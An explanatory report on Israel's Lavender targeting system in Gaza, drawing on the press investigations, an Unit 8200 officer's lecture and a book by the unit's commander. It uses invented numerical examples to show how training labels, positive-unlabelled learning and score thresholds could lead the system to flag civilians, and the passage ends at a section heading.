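# How the training labels for Israel's Lavender system were reportedly defined and checked

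## What Lavender is and how it became known

Lavender is a computer system that Israeli military intelligence used during the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. Officers who worked with it say that it rated nearly every resident of Gaza by how likely that person was to belong to the military wing of Hamas, which governed Gaza when the war began, or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. They say a high rating made a person a potential target for an air strike. The system was trained on the records of people whom the military already counted as operatives, so its ratings depended on how the military had decided who was an operative.

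The public first heard of Lavender on 3 April 2024, when the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its sister publication Local Call. The investigation, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had all served during the war and worked first-hand with AI that generated targets. +972 also shared their accounts with the Guardian, which ran its own report.

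The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) do not dispute that Lavender exists, but they reject the central claims about it. Within days, a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended its use in collecting and analysing information about alleged Hamas targets (UPI, 2024). *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024) describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing existing intelligence and says analysts may not rely on it alone to identify a target. No labelling guide, dataset or test record is public. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by RUSI, a London defence institute, acknowledges that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without access to the military's systems.

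### The system the officers described

The officers told Abraham that the military holds information, gathered through mass surveillance, on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. They said Lavender identifies characteristics that known operatives share, searches for them in the general population, and rates almost everyone from 1 to 100. It produces a list of people, while a separate system, the Gospel, marks buildings from which the army says militants operate. Another system, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people Lavender had marked and alerted officers when they entered their family homes.

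In December 2024 a Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald republished, described Lavender in much the same way, citing three people familiar with the systems. They said that sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, frequently changing address and phone number, or appearing in Hamas files could raise a person's score. They dated Lavender to 2020, whereas Abraham wrote that the military developed it to create human targets in the current war. Both accounts can be right if an older tool took on a new role, and Abraham's sources say Lavender was only an auxiliary tool until about two weeks into the fighting.

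The investigation's best-known figure comes from four of the six officers, who said that Lavender marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior. This is the peak number of people flagged, and it does not show how many of them the army struck. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that the total changed all the time, because it depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". At its peak, the list included roughly one resident in 62. The IDF statement says that Hamas has tens of thousands of militants, so the army would have expected a list of about this length, but the length does not show whether the right people were on it.

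Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, pointed out in Fortune the day after publication that the article names none of its six sources and that Fortune could not verify their accounts. The sources had a reason to stay anonymous, since describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel, according to the Post's report in the NZ Herald. Some also had a reason to speak. Abraham told Democracy Now! that members of the military had been "shocked by committing atrocities", and B. said he gave his interview partly because he thought the bombing policy endangered Israelis in the long run. But B. also defended Lavender, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, which makes him harder to dismiss as a campaigner against it.

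One officer, whom Abraham calls E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two before the army stopped it, mainly to save bombs. Another said that the army did not begin to track everyone Lavender had marked until some weeks into the war, when ground brigades entered Gaza. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless the two men served in different places and saw different parts of the campaign. The sources did agree that by April 2024 the army no longer mass-produced junior targets for strikes on homes, so their testimony about Lavender mostly concerns the autumn of 2023. More testimony has followed, including from 24 anonymous military and intelligence sources in *NAZA*, a film by Abraham and Rachel Shor that CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026) describes.

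### Incrimination before October 2023

According to Abraham's sources, in earlier wars the army used the term "human target" only for senior military operatives whom its International Law Department allowed it to kill in their own homes, even with civilians present. Because such strikes often killed the men's families too, officers marked these targets with great care.

The Israeli military calls this work "incrimination." An officer cross-checked the evidence that a person was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, then found out where the man lived and how he could be reached, and finally established in real time when he was at home. In the strict sense, incrimination means only the cross-checking, which settles whether someone is a militant whom the army may target. The other steps were for finding him. With a few dozen senior names on the list, intelligence staff could do all of this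 by hand, one person at a time.

The Post's sources, in the NZ Herald, described similar rules for the "target bank", the military's standing list of people and infrastructure it might strike. Three people said that analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources and keep updating the information. Five said that a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate a target before it entered the bank. The work was slow. Aviv Kohavi, who had recently retired as chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and that the Gospel, once running, produced 100 a day. The Gospel marks buildings, so these counts give only a rough idea of how long it took to name one person as a target.

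This account of the procedure comes from the recollections of people who knew it, and nobody has published figures on how often analysts followed it. The procedure required a trained analyst to examine the evidence about each person and reach an independent judgment, so each mistake affected only one name.

### Why the army turned to automation

On 7 October 2023 Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel, killing around 1,200 people and abducting 240. Abraham's sources said that, as part of its response, the army decided to treat every operative of Hamas's military wing as a human target, whatever his rank or military importance.

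A New York Times investigation of December 2024 supports them on this point. According to a summary by Al-Quds (2024), an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October let mid-ranking officers attack thousands of fighters and military sites that the army had not prioritised in earlier Gaza wars. AAP's wire report on the investigation, *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*, adds that the military could now hit rank-and-file militants at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of only when they were alone outside. The Times described who could order a strike and where, while Abraham's officers described whom the army would pursue, but in both accounts the military was targeting low-ranking militants from the start of the war.

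The new policy left the army without enough intelligence staff, because a procedure built for dozens of men could not handle tens of thousands at the speed the army wanted. One of Abraham's sources defended the shortcut, arguing that a senior commander was worth an officer's time, but that in war there was no time to incriminate every junior militant and the army had to accept a margin of error.

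Staff also lacked information about junior operatives, and adding analysts would not have quickly fixed that. "We didn't know who the junior operatives were," B. said, because Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war. With no list of junior names to work through, the army needed a way to find people it had never identified, rather than check people it already suspected.

If Israel had not tracked junior operatives, as B.'s remark suggests, the people it had listed before the war were probably disproportionately senior. A system trained on them would then have been used to find junior operatives based on the behaviour of commanders. This is an inference, since nobody outside the military knows the make-up of the list, and staff may have added junior names before they trained the version used in the war.

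In the first two weeks, Abraham's sources said, officers entered several thousand people into tracking programs such as "Where's Daddy?". These were the members of the Nukhba (Hamas's elite force), its anti-tank operatives, and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October, all of whom the army could define by a unit or an act. After a manual check reportedly found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time, the army authorised officers to adopt its lists wholesale. B. recalled his superiors shouting "Bring us more targets," and said that on days when targets ran out, officers attacked people with lower ratings.

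### Labels, scores and thresholds in an invented example

Three terms from machine learning help show more exactly where a mistake could enter. In an imaginary town of 1,000 people, the army has listed 20 as operatives. The answer "operative" attached to each of the 20 is a **label**, and those 20 people are the **known positives**. The other 980 are **unlabelled people**. Nobody has recorded whether they are operatives, and a few may well be.

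The system records two characteristics, called **features**, for each person in town: whether they share a chat group with a listed operative, and whether they changed phones in the past six months.

| | Known positives (20) | Unlabelled people (980) |
|---|---|---|
| Shares a chat group with a listed operative | 16 | 49 |
| Changed phones in the past six months | 12 | 98 |

Both features are much more common among the known positives, especially the chat group. Suppose the system therefore scores people by giving everyone 5 points, then adding 60 for the chat group and 30 for the new phone. Ten of the unlabelled people have both features and score 95, and another 39 have only the chat group and score 65. Everyone else scores 35 or less.

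The army now picks a **threshold**, the score above which the system flags a person as a possible target. The system flags the ten people at a threshold of 80, and 49 people if the army lowers it to 60. The 39 new names include a nurse who is in a family chat group with a listed cousin. Her score hasn't changed, and nobody has learned anything new about her. If the army had listed the cousin by mistake, the chat group would still have counted against her.

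Every number here is made up. A trained system works out its own weights from the data, usually over many features, and Lavender's weights are secret. But the example helps explain B.'s remark about where one sets the bar, which covers two separate choices. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble the known positives less closely. Broadening the definition of an operative changes who the known positives are, and therefore what the system is trained to detect. Either change can lengthen the list, and someone who saw only the total could not tell which had happened.

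### From a definition to a strike

Put in order, the testimony implies seven stages between the idea of a Hamas operative and a bomb:

1. **Define an operative.** Someone decides who counts, for instance whether a man who left Hamas years ago still does.
2. **List the known ones.** Intelligence staff apply that definition to real people, who become the known positives.
3. **Train the system.** It learns which features set the known positives apart and scores the population.
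4. **Set a threshold.** Officers choose the score at which a person becomes a possible target.
5. **Check a sample.** Staff review some of the flagged people by hand and count how many the system got right.
6. **Approve names.** An officer accepts a flagged person as a target.
7. **Authorise the strike.** A commander decides whether to attack, with what weapon and at what expected cost to civilians.

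The real sequence was less orderly, since by B.'s account the threshold kept changing after the system was in use. The IDF statement addresses the first stage and the last two. Under the procedures it describes, a person may be targeted as a member of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or for taking a direct part in hostilities. An analyst identifies the target, an intelligence officer approves it and a commander decides on the strike. The statement does not mention training. The definition, the list, the training and the threshold each affect thousands of people at once, most of whom no analyst has looked at individually. An officer approving a name deals with one person and can catch an earlier mistake only by going back to the evidence.

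## What Israeli intelligence officers said in public about training such a system

In February 2023, fourteen months before Abraham published his investigation, a serving Israeli officer known in the press only as Colonel Yoav told a conference at Tel Aviv University how his unit trained a machine to find militants. He headed data science and AI at Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit. According to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024), he described a tool that used machine learning "for finding new terrorists". It compiled surveillance data and rated people by how likely they were to have ties to a militant group. Yoav said the unit first used it in Gaza in 2021.

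Yoav spoke openly and in his official role, before anyone had accused the army of misusing Lavender, so the main objection to Abraham's anonymous sources doesn't apply to his account. But he was presenting his own unit's achievements, and the press reports of his talk contain no mention of mistakes or an error rate.

### The list the system started from

Three Israeli outlets covered the lecture, and their accounts differ on what data the system was given. According to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, Yoav said the system locates dangerous people on the basis of "a list of previously incriminated people". Ynet, a news site, reported that the system picked out the leaders of Hamas rocket units "from a large pool of known militants".

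In the Israel Defense version, the listed people are examples, and the system looks for others who resemble them. In Ynet's version, the army already regards everyone in the pool as a militant, and the system only sorts them, so it could not turn a civilian into a suspect. The Israel Defense version is more likely to be right because it fits both Yoav's phrase about finding new terrorists and the training method he named, which requires people outside the list.

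If Yoav meant "incriminated" in the military's strict sense, every label began as a person's independent judgment about one individual. None of the reports explains who was on the list, how old the entries were, or whether anyone removed people who had left the group. Human Rights Watch worries about the definition behind such a list because, in the West Bank, the military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as terrorist groups and detained people merely for belonging to them. It has no evidence that similarly broad definitions shaped the training data for Gaza. If they did, the system would have learned to flag people who were never fighters.

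Yoav's example of success was the May 2021 war in Gaza, which Israel called Operation Guardian of the Walls. He said the unit's tools had helped the army target at least one commander of a Hamas missile squad and one from an anti-tank unit. He also spoke of 200 new targets, though reports word this differently. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander* reports that he said new digital methods "helped produce 200 new target assets" in ten days, while Ynet wrote of 200 targets "for elimination". An asset could be a building or a person, and Yoav's centre had more than one tool, so the figure doesn't show that this one system found 200 militants.

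### The steps Colonel Yoav named

In Yoav's outline of the method, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, the unit takes "original subgroups", calculates their close circle of personal connections, calculates relevant features, ranks the results and determines thresholds. It then uses feedback from intelligence officers to improve the algorithm. Finally, classified digital platforms locate the targets.

Most of this matches the invented town in the previous section. The original subgroups are the known positives, and the ranking comes from the score. The plural "subgroups" suggests that the unit started from people in a particular role, such as anti-tank commanders, and looked for more people in the same role, which is a narrower task than finding every member of Hamas.

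The close circle could be a feature, so that contact with a listed person raises someone's score, or a filter, so that the system considers only people with such contacts. Abraham's sources said that Lavender scored nearly everyone in Gaza, which a strict filter would rule out. Either Yoav was describing a feature, or the 2021 tool searched a smaller group than Lavender later did. In both cases the search begins with whom a person knows, and the people who know a commander include his brother, doctor and landlord.

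People choose the threshold after they have seen the ranking. A ranked list has no natural point where operatives stop and civilians begin, so the cutoff depends partly on how many targets the army wants and how many mistakes it will accept.

The feedback from officers matters most for the quality of the labels, and it can correct errors or multiply them depending on whether officers judge each case independently. Suppose the system flags 50 people, and officers examine the evidence on each and find that 30 are operatives and 20 are not. The unit can add the 30 to the known positives and record the 20 as confirmed negatives, which the original list did not contain. Both additions improve the next ranking. If the officers are in a hurry and accept all 50, 20 civilians join the known positives, and the system starts looking for more people like them. The reports of the lecture do not explain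 what kind of feedback the officers gave.

Yoav also said that his unit had updated its systems 150 times in the ten days of the 2021 war, or about once every hour and a half. He explained that wartime produced many "edge cases" that made the platforms "go crazy". Some of these updates may have been ordinary software repairs. If others changed the training data or the weights, officers were using a slightly different system from one shift to the next, and a test of one version would not show how well a later one worked.

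### Who chooses the features

The press reports of the lecture do not list any features, but a book by the head of Unit 8200 does. *The Human-Machine Team* (Y.S., 2021) describes how an army could build what its author calls a "targets machine". He wrote it during a year of study at the National Defense University in Washington and signed it only with his rank, brigadier general, and his initials. Human Rights Watch identifies him as Yossi Sariel.

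Y.S. wanted as much varied data as possible, including pictures, mobile phone data, phone contacts and social media connections. He thought the best model combines a few strong features drawn from classified intelligence with hundreds or thousands of weak ones. His examples of weak features were being in a WhatsApp group with a member of the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah, getting a new phone every few months, and changing address frequently. He wrote that analysts can build the model and that a machine can build at least part of it. A person may therefore decide what counts as suspicious, or it may emerge from the data without anyone deciding it. He did not say how Unit 8200 divided the work in practice.

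His case study is about finding hidden rocket launchers in Lebanon and working out whether fighters are manning them, so its targets are places. Human Rights Watch nevertheless thinks the book may offer some insight into Lavender. The Washington Post's later reporting supports this view, because its sources named almost the same features when they described how Lavender scores people in Gaza. This is not fully independent confirmation, because the book had been in print for three years by then and Abraham had drawn attention to it.

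War also changes how well these features indicate militancy. On 13 October 2023 the military ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south. Human Rights Watch notes, in discussing phone tracking, that people in conflict zones often change numbers and devices. A new address or phone may have been a weak sign of militancy in 2022, but by late October 2023 a large part of the population would have had one. Y.S. warned more generally that each war is a singular event, that the enemy tries to confuse the machine, and that a model chosen from experience of earlier wars will not fit the current one. It is not publicly known whether the unit reweighted such features after the evacuation.

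Y.S. also suggested deriving features from the questions that analysts put to intelligence databases, and from the answers. If an analyst once searched for people who usually sleep at eleven but had lately been awake between one and four in the morning, both the search and its results could become features. He estimated that intelligence organisations ask hundreds of thousands of such questions a month.

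This brings human expertise into the model, but it carries a risk he did not discuss. Analysts mostly ask about people they already suspect, so known positives will have appeared in many searches. A feature that records this would separate listed from unlisted people very well, but it would mainly measure how closely the army had examined someone. An innocent man whom analysts had once investigated and cleared could score highly for that reason alone.

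Y.S. proposed testing the machine with a control group of targets "that we know for certain already exist", then on data not used in training. He thought a match of 70 or 80 per cent was usually good enough, though he did not define a match. A control group made up only of real targets can show how many of them the machine finds, but not how many of the other places it flags are empty or full of civilians.

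Another case study in the book is closer to Lavender because it concerns people. After a wave of attacks in Israel in 2015 by individuals acting alone, intelligence staff gave the machine characteristics of past attackers and used it to help develop a profile of potential attackers. The machine then identified suspects, and people checked them and decided how to act. Y.S. wrote that this prevented tens of attacks a month. The labels were unusually reliable because they were based on who had carried out an attack, whereas an analyst has to infer whether someone belongs to an armed group.

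Throughout the book, Y.S. insists that people stay in the process. He compared the ideal partnership to Rabbi Yohanan's in the Talmud, with a study partner who met every idea with 24 reasons why it was wrong. After the partner died, his replacement, a brilliant student, gave 24 reasons why the rabbi was right, and the rabbi despaired because he learned nothing from agreement. Siman-Tov (2022), in *How Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming Israeli Intelligence Collection*, likewise reported the Unit 8200 commander's view that machines lack context and ethics and will not replace people in intelligence decisions.

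But Y.S. also called people a "human bottleneck", both in finding targets and in approving them. He imagined 80,000 targets ready before a war and 1,500 new ones every day during it. A reviewer who raises 24 objections to each target slows such a system down, and the book does not explain how to keep this review and still produce that many targets.

### Learning from a list without confirmed negatives

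According to Human Rights Watch, the tool in the lecture relied on **positive-unlabelled learning**. Most classifiers learn from two sets of examples, such as emails people have marked as spam and emails they have marked as genuine. An intelligence service has a list of militants it has identified but no matching list of people it has cleared, because nobody spends weeks confirming that someone is not a militant. Everyone who is not on the list is therefore unlabelled.

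Human Rights Watch describes the training data as "labeled (positive) and unlabeled (negative)". Calling the unlabelled people "negative" is a mistake, because some of them are members, and the purpose of the system is to find them.

*Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) describes the same problem in biology. Elkan and Noto wanted to find proteins missing from a database of more than 4,000 proteins that help carry signals across cell membranes. A biologist asked for examples of proteins that do not belong in the database could answer only "all other proteins", which would include the missing ones.

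Their solution begins with a step that looks wrong. They train an ordinary classifier to tell the listed examples from all the others, as though the others were negatives. (This may be where the confusion in the Human Rights Watch document comes from.) The classifier then estimates how likely an example is to be on the list, which is not yet the answer anyone wants. With people in place of proteins, and x standing for a person's features, the second step converts one probability into the other:

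P(member | x) = P(listed | x) / c

Here P(member | x) is the probability that someone with features x is a member, P(listed | x) is the probability that such a person is on the list, and c is the probability that a member is on the list. To be on the list, a person has to be a member and the army has to have found him, so P(listed | x) equals P(member | x) multiplied by c. Dividing both sides by c gives the formula.

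In an invented example, 1,000 people have the same features and 40 of them are on the list, so P(listed | x) is 0.04. If the army has listed one member in five, c is 0.2, and the 40 listed members imply that the group has 200 members. The probability that any one of the 1,000 is a member is therefore 0.04 / 0.2, or 0.2. For someone who is not on the list, it is slightly lower, about 0.17, because the other 160 members are among the 960 unlisted people.

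If the army flagged all 960 people, roughly five out of six would be civilians. This can happen even when the method works exactly as intended, because a probability does not establish whether a particular person is a civilian.

The formula holds only if every member has the same chance c of being on the list, whatever his features. Elkan and Noto call this assumption "selected completely at random". They wrote that progress is impossible without some assumption about which positives get labelled.

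If the assumption holds, the army may not need to know c. Dividing every probability by c leaves their order unchanged, so the people most likely to be on the list are also the people most likely to be members. Yoav's outline, in which the unit ranks people and then determines a threshold, would work without c. But the unit would then have only a ranking, and could not tell whether 90% or 10% of the people just above its threshold were members.

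To estimate c, Elkan and Noto hold back some of the listed examples, run the classifier on them and average the results. In a trial with artificial data, in which they had labelled a fifth of the positives, this gave 0.1928, close to the true value of 0.2. The estimate can be badly wrong, however, if listed examples do not look clearly different from negatives. If the 1,000 people above were the entire population, the classifier would give each of the 40 listed members 0.04, so the average would also be 0.04. Dividing 0.04 by 0.04 gives 1, and the method would classify all 1,000 people as members when only 200 are. Real populations contain clearer cases than this, but whenever members and civilians share the same features, the estimate of c tends to be too low and the probability of membership too high. Considerable overlap is likely in Gaza, where fighters live among relatives and neighbours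 and use the same phone networks.

Elkan and Noto also tested their methods on real protein records. They used 2,453 listed records and 4,906 unlabelled ones, and had already worked out by hand that 348 of the unlabelled records belonged in the database. They could therefore check the classifier's answers, and found that their methods did better than the best earlier one. The army lacked this kind of knowledge, and an equivalent test in Gaza would require someone to establish the real status of thousands of people who were not on the list. Without it, even measuring performance is difficult. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows that the usual measures are biased on such data, and that correcting them requires knowing what share of the unlabelled examples are positive.

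### When the list leans towards commanders

The random-draw assumption is doubtful for Hamas. If Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, as B. told Abraham, a commander was much more likely than a junior fighter to be on the list, so no single c fits both.

Suppose the 1,000 people in the example have the habits of junior fighters, and the army has listed only one junior fighter in twenty. Then c is 0.05 for this group, the 40 listed people imply 800 members, and the probability of membership is 0.04 / 0.05, or 0.8. An analyst who assumed that c was 0.2 for everyone would estimate the probability at 0.2, a quarter of the correct value.

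On its own, this error protects people because it makes the system too cautious about juniors. The harm to civilians comes from the ranking. The table below compares that junior-like group with an equally large group whose features resemble those of commanders. All the numbers are invented.

| | Commander-like features | Junior-like features |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 1,000 | 1,000 |
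| On the army's list | 100 | 40 |
| P(listed \| x), which sets the ranking | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Share of members whom the army has listed | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20 |
| Members, listed and unlisted | 200 | 800 |
| Members among the unlisted people | 100 of 900 | 760 of 960 |

The system ranks the commander-like group higher, although four fifths of the people in it are civilians. These might be officials, relatives or drivers whose daily contact with commanders leaves similar traces in the data. At any threshold between 0.04 and 0.10, the system flags 900 unlisted people, 800 of them civilians, and misses all 760 unlisted members in the junior-like group. Officers who lowered the threshold to find more junior fighters would flag those 800 civilians before anyone in the junior-like group.

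In the example, a commander is ten times as likely as a junior to be on the list, while people in the junior-like group are only four times as likely to be members. The ranking flips because the first ratio is larger than the second, and a milder bias would leave it in the right order. Nobody outside the military knows either ratio for Hamas, so the table shows how the failure works but is not evidence that Lavender failed this way.

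Statisticians know this problem well, and *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* describes learning from a biased sample of positives as particularly challenging. According to its abstract, existing methods either make overly restrictive assumptions about how the labels arose or need an estimate of each positive example's chance of being labelled. For Hamas, that estimate would be how likely the army was to have noticed each kind of member. To make it for junior fighters, the army would need a fair idea of how many there were and how they behaved, which is roughly what B. said it did not know.

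The army could have reduced the bias by adding junior names from captured Hamas files, or by using officers' feedback on the first junior suspects to correct the list. Yoav's "subgroups" would help too. If the unit trained the system only on anti-tank commanders to find other anti-tank commanders, the assumption would need to hold only within that role, which is much easier to believe. This may be why the tool impressed its makers in 2021, when the successes Yoav reported were in finding commanders. The system that Abraham's sources described had a broader task, since the army now wanted to find members of every rank. Good results with commanders would not have shown that the system could do this.

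The formula also requires that everyone on the list really is a member. Elkan and Noto could rely on this because biologists had curated their database. One insider has said that Lavender's training data included civil defence workers. If he is right, the system partly learned to recognise civil defence workers, and neither a random draw nor a better estimate of c would fix that.

Human Rights Watch goes further and argues that the technique relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" and is not an adequate tool for identifying lawful targets. "Guesswork" is too strong a description of the mathematics, which gives correct probabilities when its conditions hold and the classifier is accurate, but it is a fairer description of using the method on a population where nobody has checked those conditions. Biologists can leave an assumption untested because ranking a protein too high wastes only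 an afternoon of laboratory work.

### Whether the lecture described Lavender

None of the three press reports of the lecture names the system. Israel Defense describes it as joining two earlier tools, the Alchemist and the Gospel, so Yoav was not talking about the Gospel. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or another one built on the same technology. This is a strong inference from closely matching descriptions. Yoav's tool and Lavender, as Abraham's sources described it, both started from people the military had already identified, looked for shared characteristics, ranked others by resemblance and relied on a threshold that humans set. The dates also fit, since the Washington Post's sources traced Lavender to 2020 and Yoav's unit used its tool in May 2021.

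The army publicly describes Lavender much more modestly, as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, quotes the military's statement that Lavender is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The military has denied that its statements conflict with Yoav's lecture.

The military has a point about confirmation. A system of the kind Yoav described identifies people who resemble listed operatives, which does not confirm that they are operatives, and he would not call them confirmed. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, make a similar defence, arguing that such tools are only "a very preliminary" part of targeting, according to Opinio Juris. On this view, the machine suggests names and analysts still do the incriminating.

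The word "database" is harder to reconcile with Yoav's lecture. Cross-referencing combines what different sources have already recorded about a person, whereas Yoav described a system that compares people's behaviour with that of others to find new suspects whom no source had named as militants. The two descriptions can both be accurate if Lavender stores the intelligence while another program does the scoring, or if the military counts a score as one more layer of information about a person. In either case, the officers' claim that people in Gaza received scores could still be true, but it would remain unclear how much weight those scores carried.

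That depends on what analysts did with the names afterwards. The scale had also grown since the lecture. In May 2021 the unit's digital methods helped produce about 20 new targets a day, few enough for analysts to investigate each one. Lavender reportedly flagged as many as 37,000 people. At 20 a day, investigating them all would have taken about five years.

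## Insiders' accounts of who was labelled a Hamas operative

Only one source in Abraham's investigation described whose data was used to train Lavender. He had worked with the military data science team that trained the system, and he told Abraham that the team "used the term 'Hamas operative' loosely" and included civil defence workers in the training data. He also said that the system was given data on employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

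Lavender reportedly drew on data about most of Gaza's residents, so the data would have included ministry employees under any definition of "Hamas operative". Abraham does not say outright whether the team labelled these employees as operatives or left them unlabelled, but the source's complaint about a loose use of the term makes little sense unless the team gave them that label.

The source may have meant one group or several. Gaza's interior ministry runs both the police and civil defence (the fire and rescue service), so the "employees" could be the same rescue workers or include police officers and clerks. The article does not say how many of them were on the list or when the team added them. The source called their inclusion a "decision", which suggests that somebody chose a broad definition rather than making mistakes in individual cases.

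The source presumably meant people whom the team listed because of their jobs. If the team had listed only rescue workers who also fought for Hamas, the label would have been correct and the team would not have been using the term loosely. No one else who spoke to the investigation was as close to the training, but he is a single anonymous source, and no published document supports his account.

If he is right, the team trained Lavender on a broader definition than the one in the IDF's stated targeting rules. A job in the fire service does not by itself make someone a member of an armed group or a direct participant in hostilities.

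### Helpers, former members and minors

A source critical of Lavender's accuracy told Abraham that there was "a vague boundary" around who counted as a Hamas operative. The source gave the examples of someone who draws no salary from Hamas but helps it "with all sorts of things" and someone who used to belong to it. Abraham doesn't identify this source or the one from the data science team by a letter, so the two could be the same person.

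To label people who helped Hamas, the team must decide which activities make someone an operative. Salary would be a poor test, because Hamas governed Gaza and paid ordinary civil servants, while a man who stored rockets in his cellar might be unpaid. Labels for former members can also become outdated. A man who left Hamas in 2015 and now runs a shop is still labelled an operative unless someone removes him from the training data. If the team then trains the system on his recent phone data, the system learns to associate a shopkeeper's habits with operatives.

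Two other remarks in the article suggest where officers drew these lines during the war. A., who served in a target operation room, said the army could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform "in the past year or two". Another source said Lavender marked some minors, because operatives were normally over 17 but "that was not a condition". Both described whom the army flagged or attacked, and the people who compiled the training list may have followed different rules.

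Outside descriptions of Lavender disagree on what its score measures. Abraham writes that it rates how likely a person is to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, while Human Rights Watch refers to membership of an armed group. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), which discusses military decision-support systems, says Lavender ranks people by how likely they are to pose a threat. A retired fighter fits none of these descriptions well, and an unpaid courier might fit only the last. In practice, the score measures how closely a person resembles the people labelled as operatives in the training data.

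### A wider definition and a lower threshold

Officer B., who used Lavender's output, told Abraham that a Hamas operative was at times "defined more broadly", and that the machine then started bringing up "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". He said these people helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers, and he thought it a shame to waste bombs on them. He also said that on a day without targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

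Readers often merge B.'s account with the one from the data science team because both mention civil defence workers. Emelie Andersin, a doctoral researcher at Leiden, does so in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*. She writes that the army lowered the bar for being a Hamas operative, and that civil defence and police workers came to count as Hamas members as a result. The two accounts are easy to confuse because B. mentioned a "bar" and a definition almost together. But only changing the known positives changes what the system learns, and therefore people's scores.

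B.'s broader definition could have worked in at least three ways. The data science team could have added police and civil defence workers to the known positives and retrained the system. Officers could have kept the existing scores and lowered the threshold. Or the army could at first have removed known policemen and rescue workers from the output by hand, then stopped.

B.'s wording gives some support to the idea that Lavender was retrained. He named particular occupations, whereas a lower threshold alone would probably add a more mixed group of relatives, neighbours and acquaintances. Unit 8200 also seems to have been able to retrain at short notice, since Colonel Yoav reported about 150 updates during the May 2021 war. But Abraham introduces the remark to explain what happens when officers lower the threshold, and changing one number is much easier than retraining a system. It is unclear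 from the article whether anyone retrained Lavender.

A lowered threshold would be easier for the army to undo than a mistake in the training labels. An officer can raise the threshold the same day, which removes the extra names from the list. If the training data labels the wrong people as Hamas operatives, someone has to find and remove those examples and train the system again. Until then, the mistake affects the ranking at every threshold.

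B. partly corroborates the source from the data science team, because a system trained on civil defence workers would probably flag more of them. But Abraham's sources also said that police and civil defence workers sometimes communicated in similar patterns to operatives, so a system trained only on real militants might also have flagged some of them.

### How wrong labels spread

The source from the data science team told Abraham that, even if one believed the rescue workers deserved to be killed, training Lavender on their communication profiles made it more likely to select civilians by mistake. He said it meant including "many people with a civilian communication profile as potential targets".

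His reasoning can be written as an equation. Suppose that a share *a* of the known positives are civil servants and the rest are militants. The profile that the system learns is then a mixture of the two:

L(x) = (1 − a) M(x) + a C(x)

Here x is a set of features, and M(x), C(x) and L(x) are how common those features are among militants, among the civil servants and on the list. Jain, White and Radivojac (2016), in *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data*, use an equation of the same form for lists that contain mistakes.

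In an invented town of 100,000 people, the army has listed 800 militants and adds 200 civil defence workers to the list, so *a* is 0.2. The system sorts everyone into three patterns of phone use. People with the "fighter" pattern switch their phones off for days at a time. People with the "responder" pattern belong to a duty-roster chat group and make a burst of calls after every explosion. Everyone else has the "ordinary" pattern. Half of the militants show the fighter pattern and 5% show the responder pattern. Among the civil defence workers, 80% show the responder pattern and none show the fighter pattern.

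| | Fighter | Responder | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the town | 2,000 | 2,000 | 96,000 |
| Militants on the list | 400 | 40 | 360 |
| Civil defence workers on the list | 0 | 160 | 40 |
| Share listed, counting militants only | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Share listed, counting both groups | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |

The share listed determines the ranking. The responder pattern appears in 5% of entries on the original list and, by the equation, in 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 80%, or 20%, of entries on the mixed list. The score of everyone in town with that pattern rises fivefold, while the other two scores barely change.

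Suppose the army flags every unlisted person whose pattern scores above 5%. If the list contains only militants, the army flags the 1,600 unlisted people with the fighter pattern. If it uses the mixed list, it also flags 1,800 people with the responder pattern, including ambulance drivers, nurses on call and power line repair crews. If 120 of those 1,800 are militants the army had not yet found, the other 1,680 are civilians, more than eight times the 200 names wrongly added to the list.

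An army that regards all civil defence workers as operatives would dispute this count. If 380 of the 1,680 people work in civil defence, the system was right about them by the army's broad definition, but the other 1,300 are mistakes under either definition. This was the source's point, and it holds whether or not civil defence workers are lawful targets.

The example also shows why B.'s experience is hard to interpret. At a threshold of 15%, the mixed list flags nobody with the responder pattern, so the bad labels could go unnoticed until officers lowered the threshold on a slow day. Even if the list contained only militants, a threshold of 1% would also flag the responders. An officer who saw rescue workers flagged could not tell from that alone whether the labels or the threshold was the cause.

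How much of this happened in Gaza depends largely on *a*, which nobody has disclosed. If the army in the example had added eight civil defence workers, about 1% of the list, the responder score would have risen from 2% to about 2.3%, and the 5% threshold would have flagged none of the responders. The source's phrase "many people" may be accurate, but outsiders cannot check it without knowing how many such workers were in the data.

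### Why random mistakes do less harm

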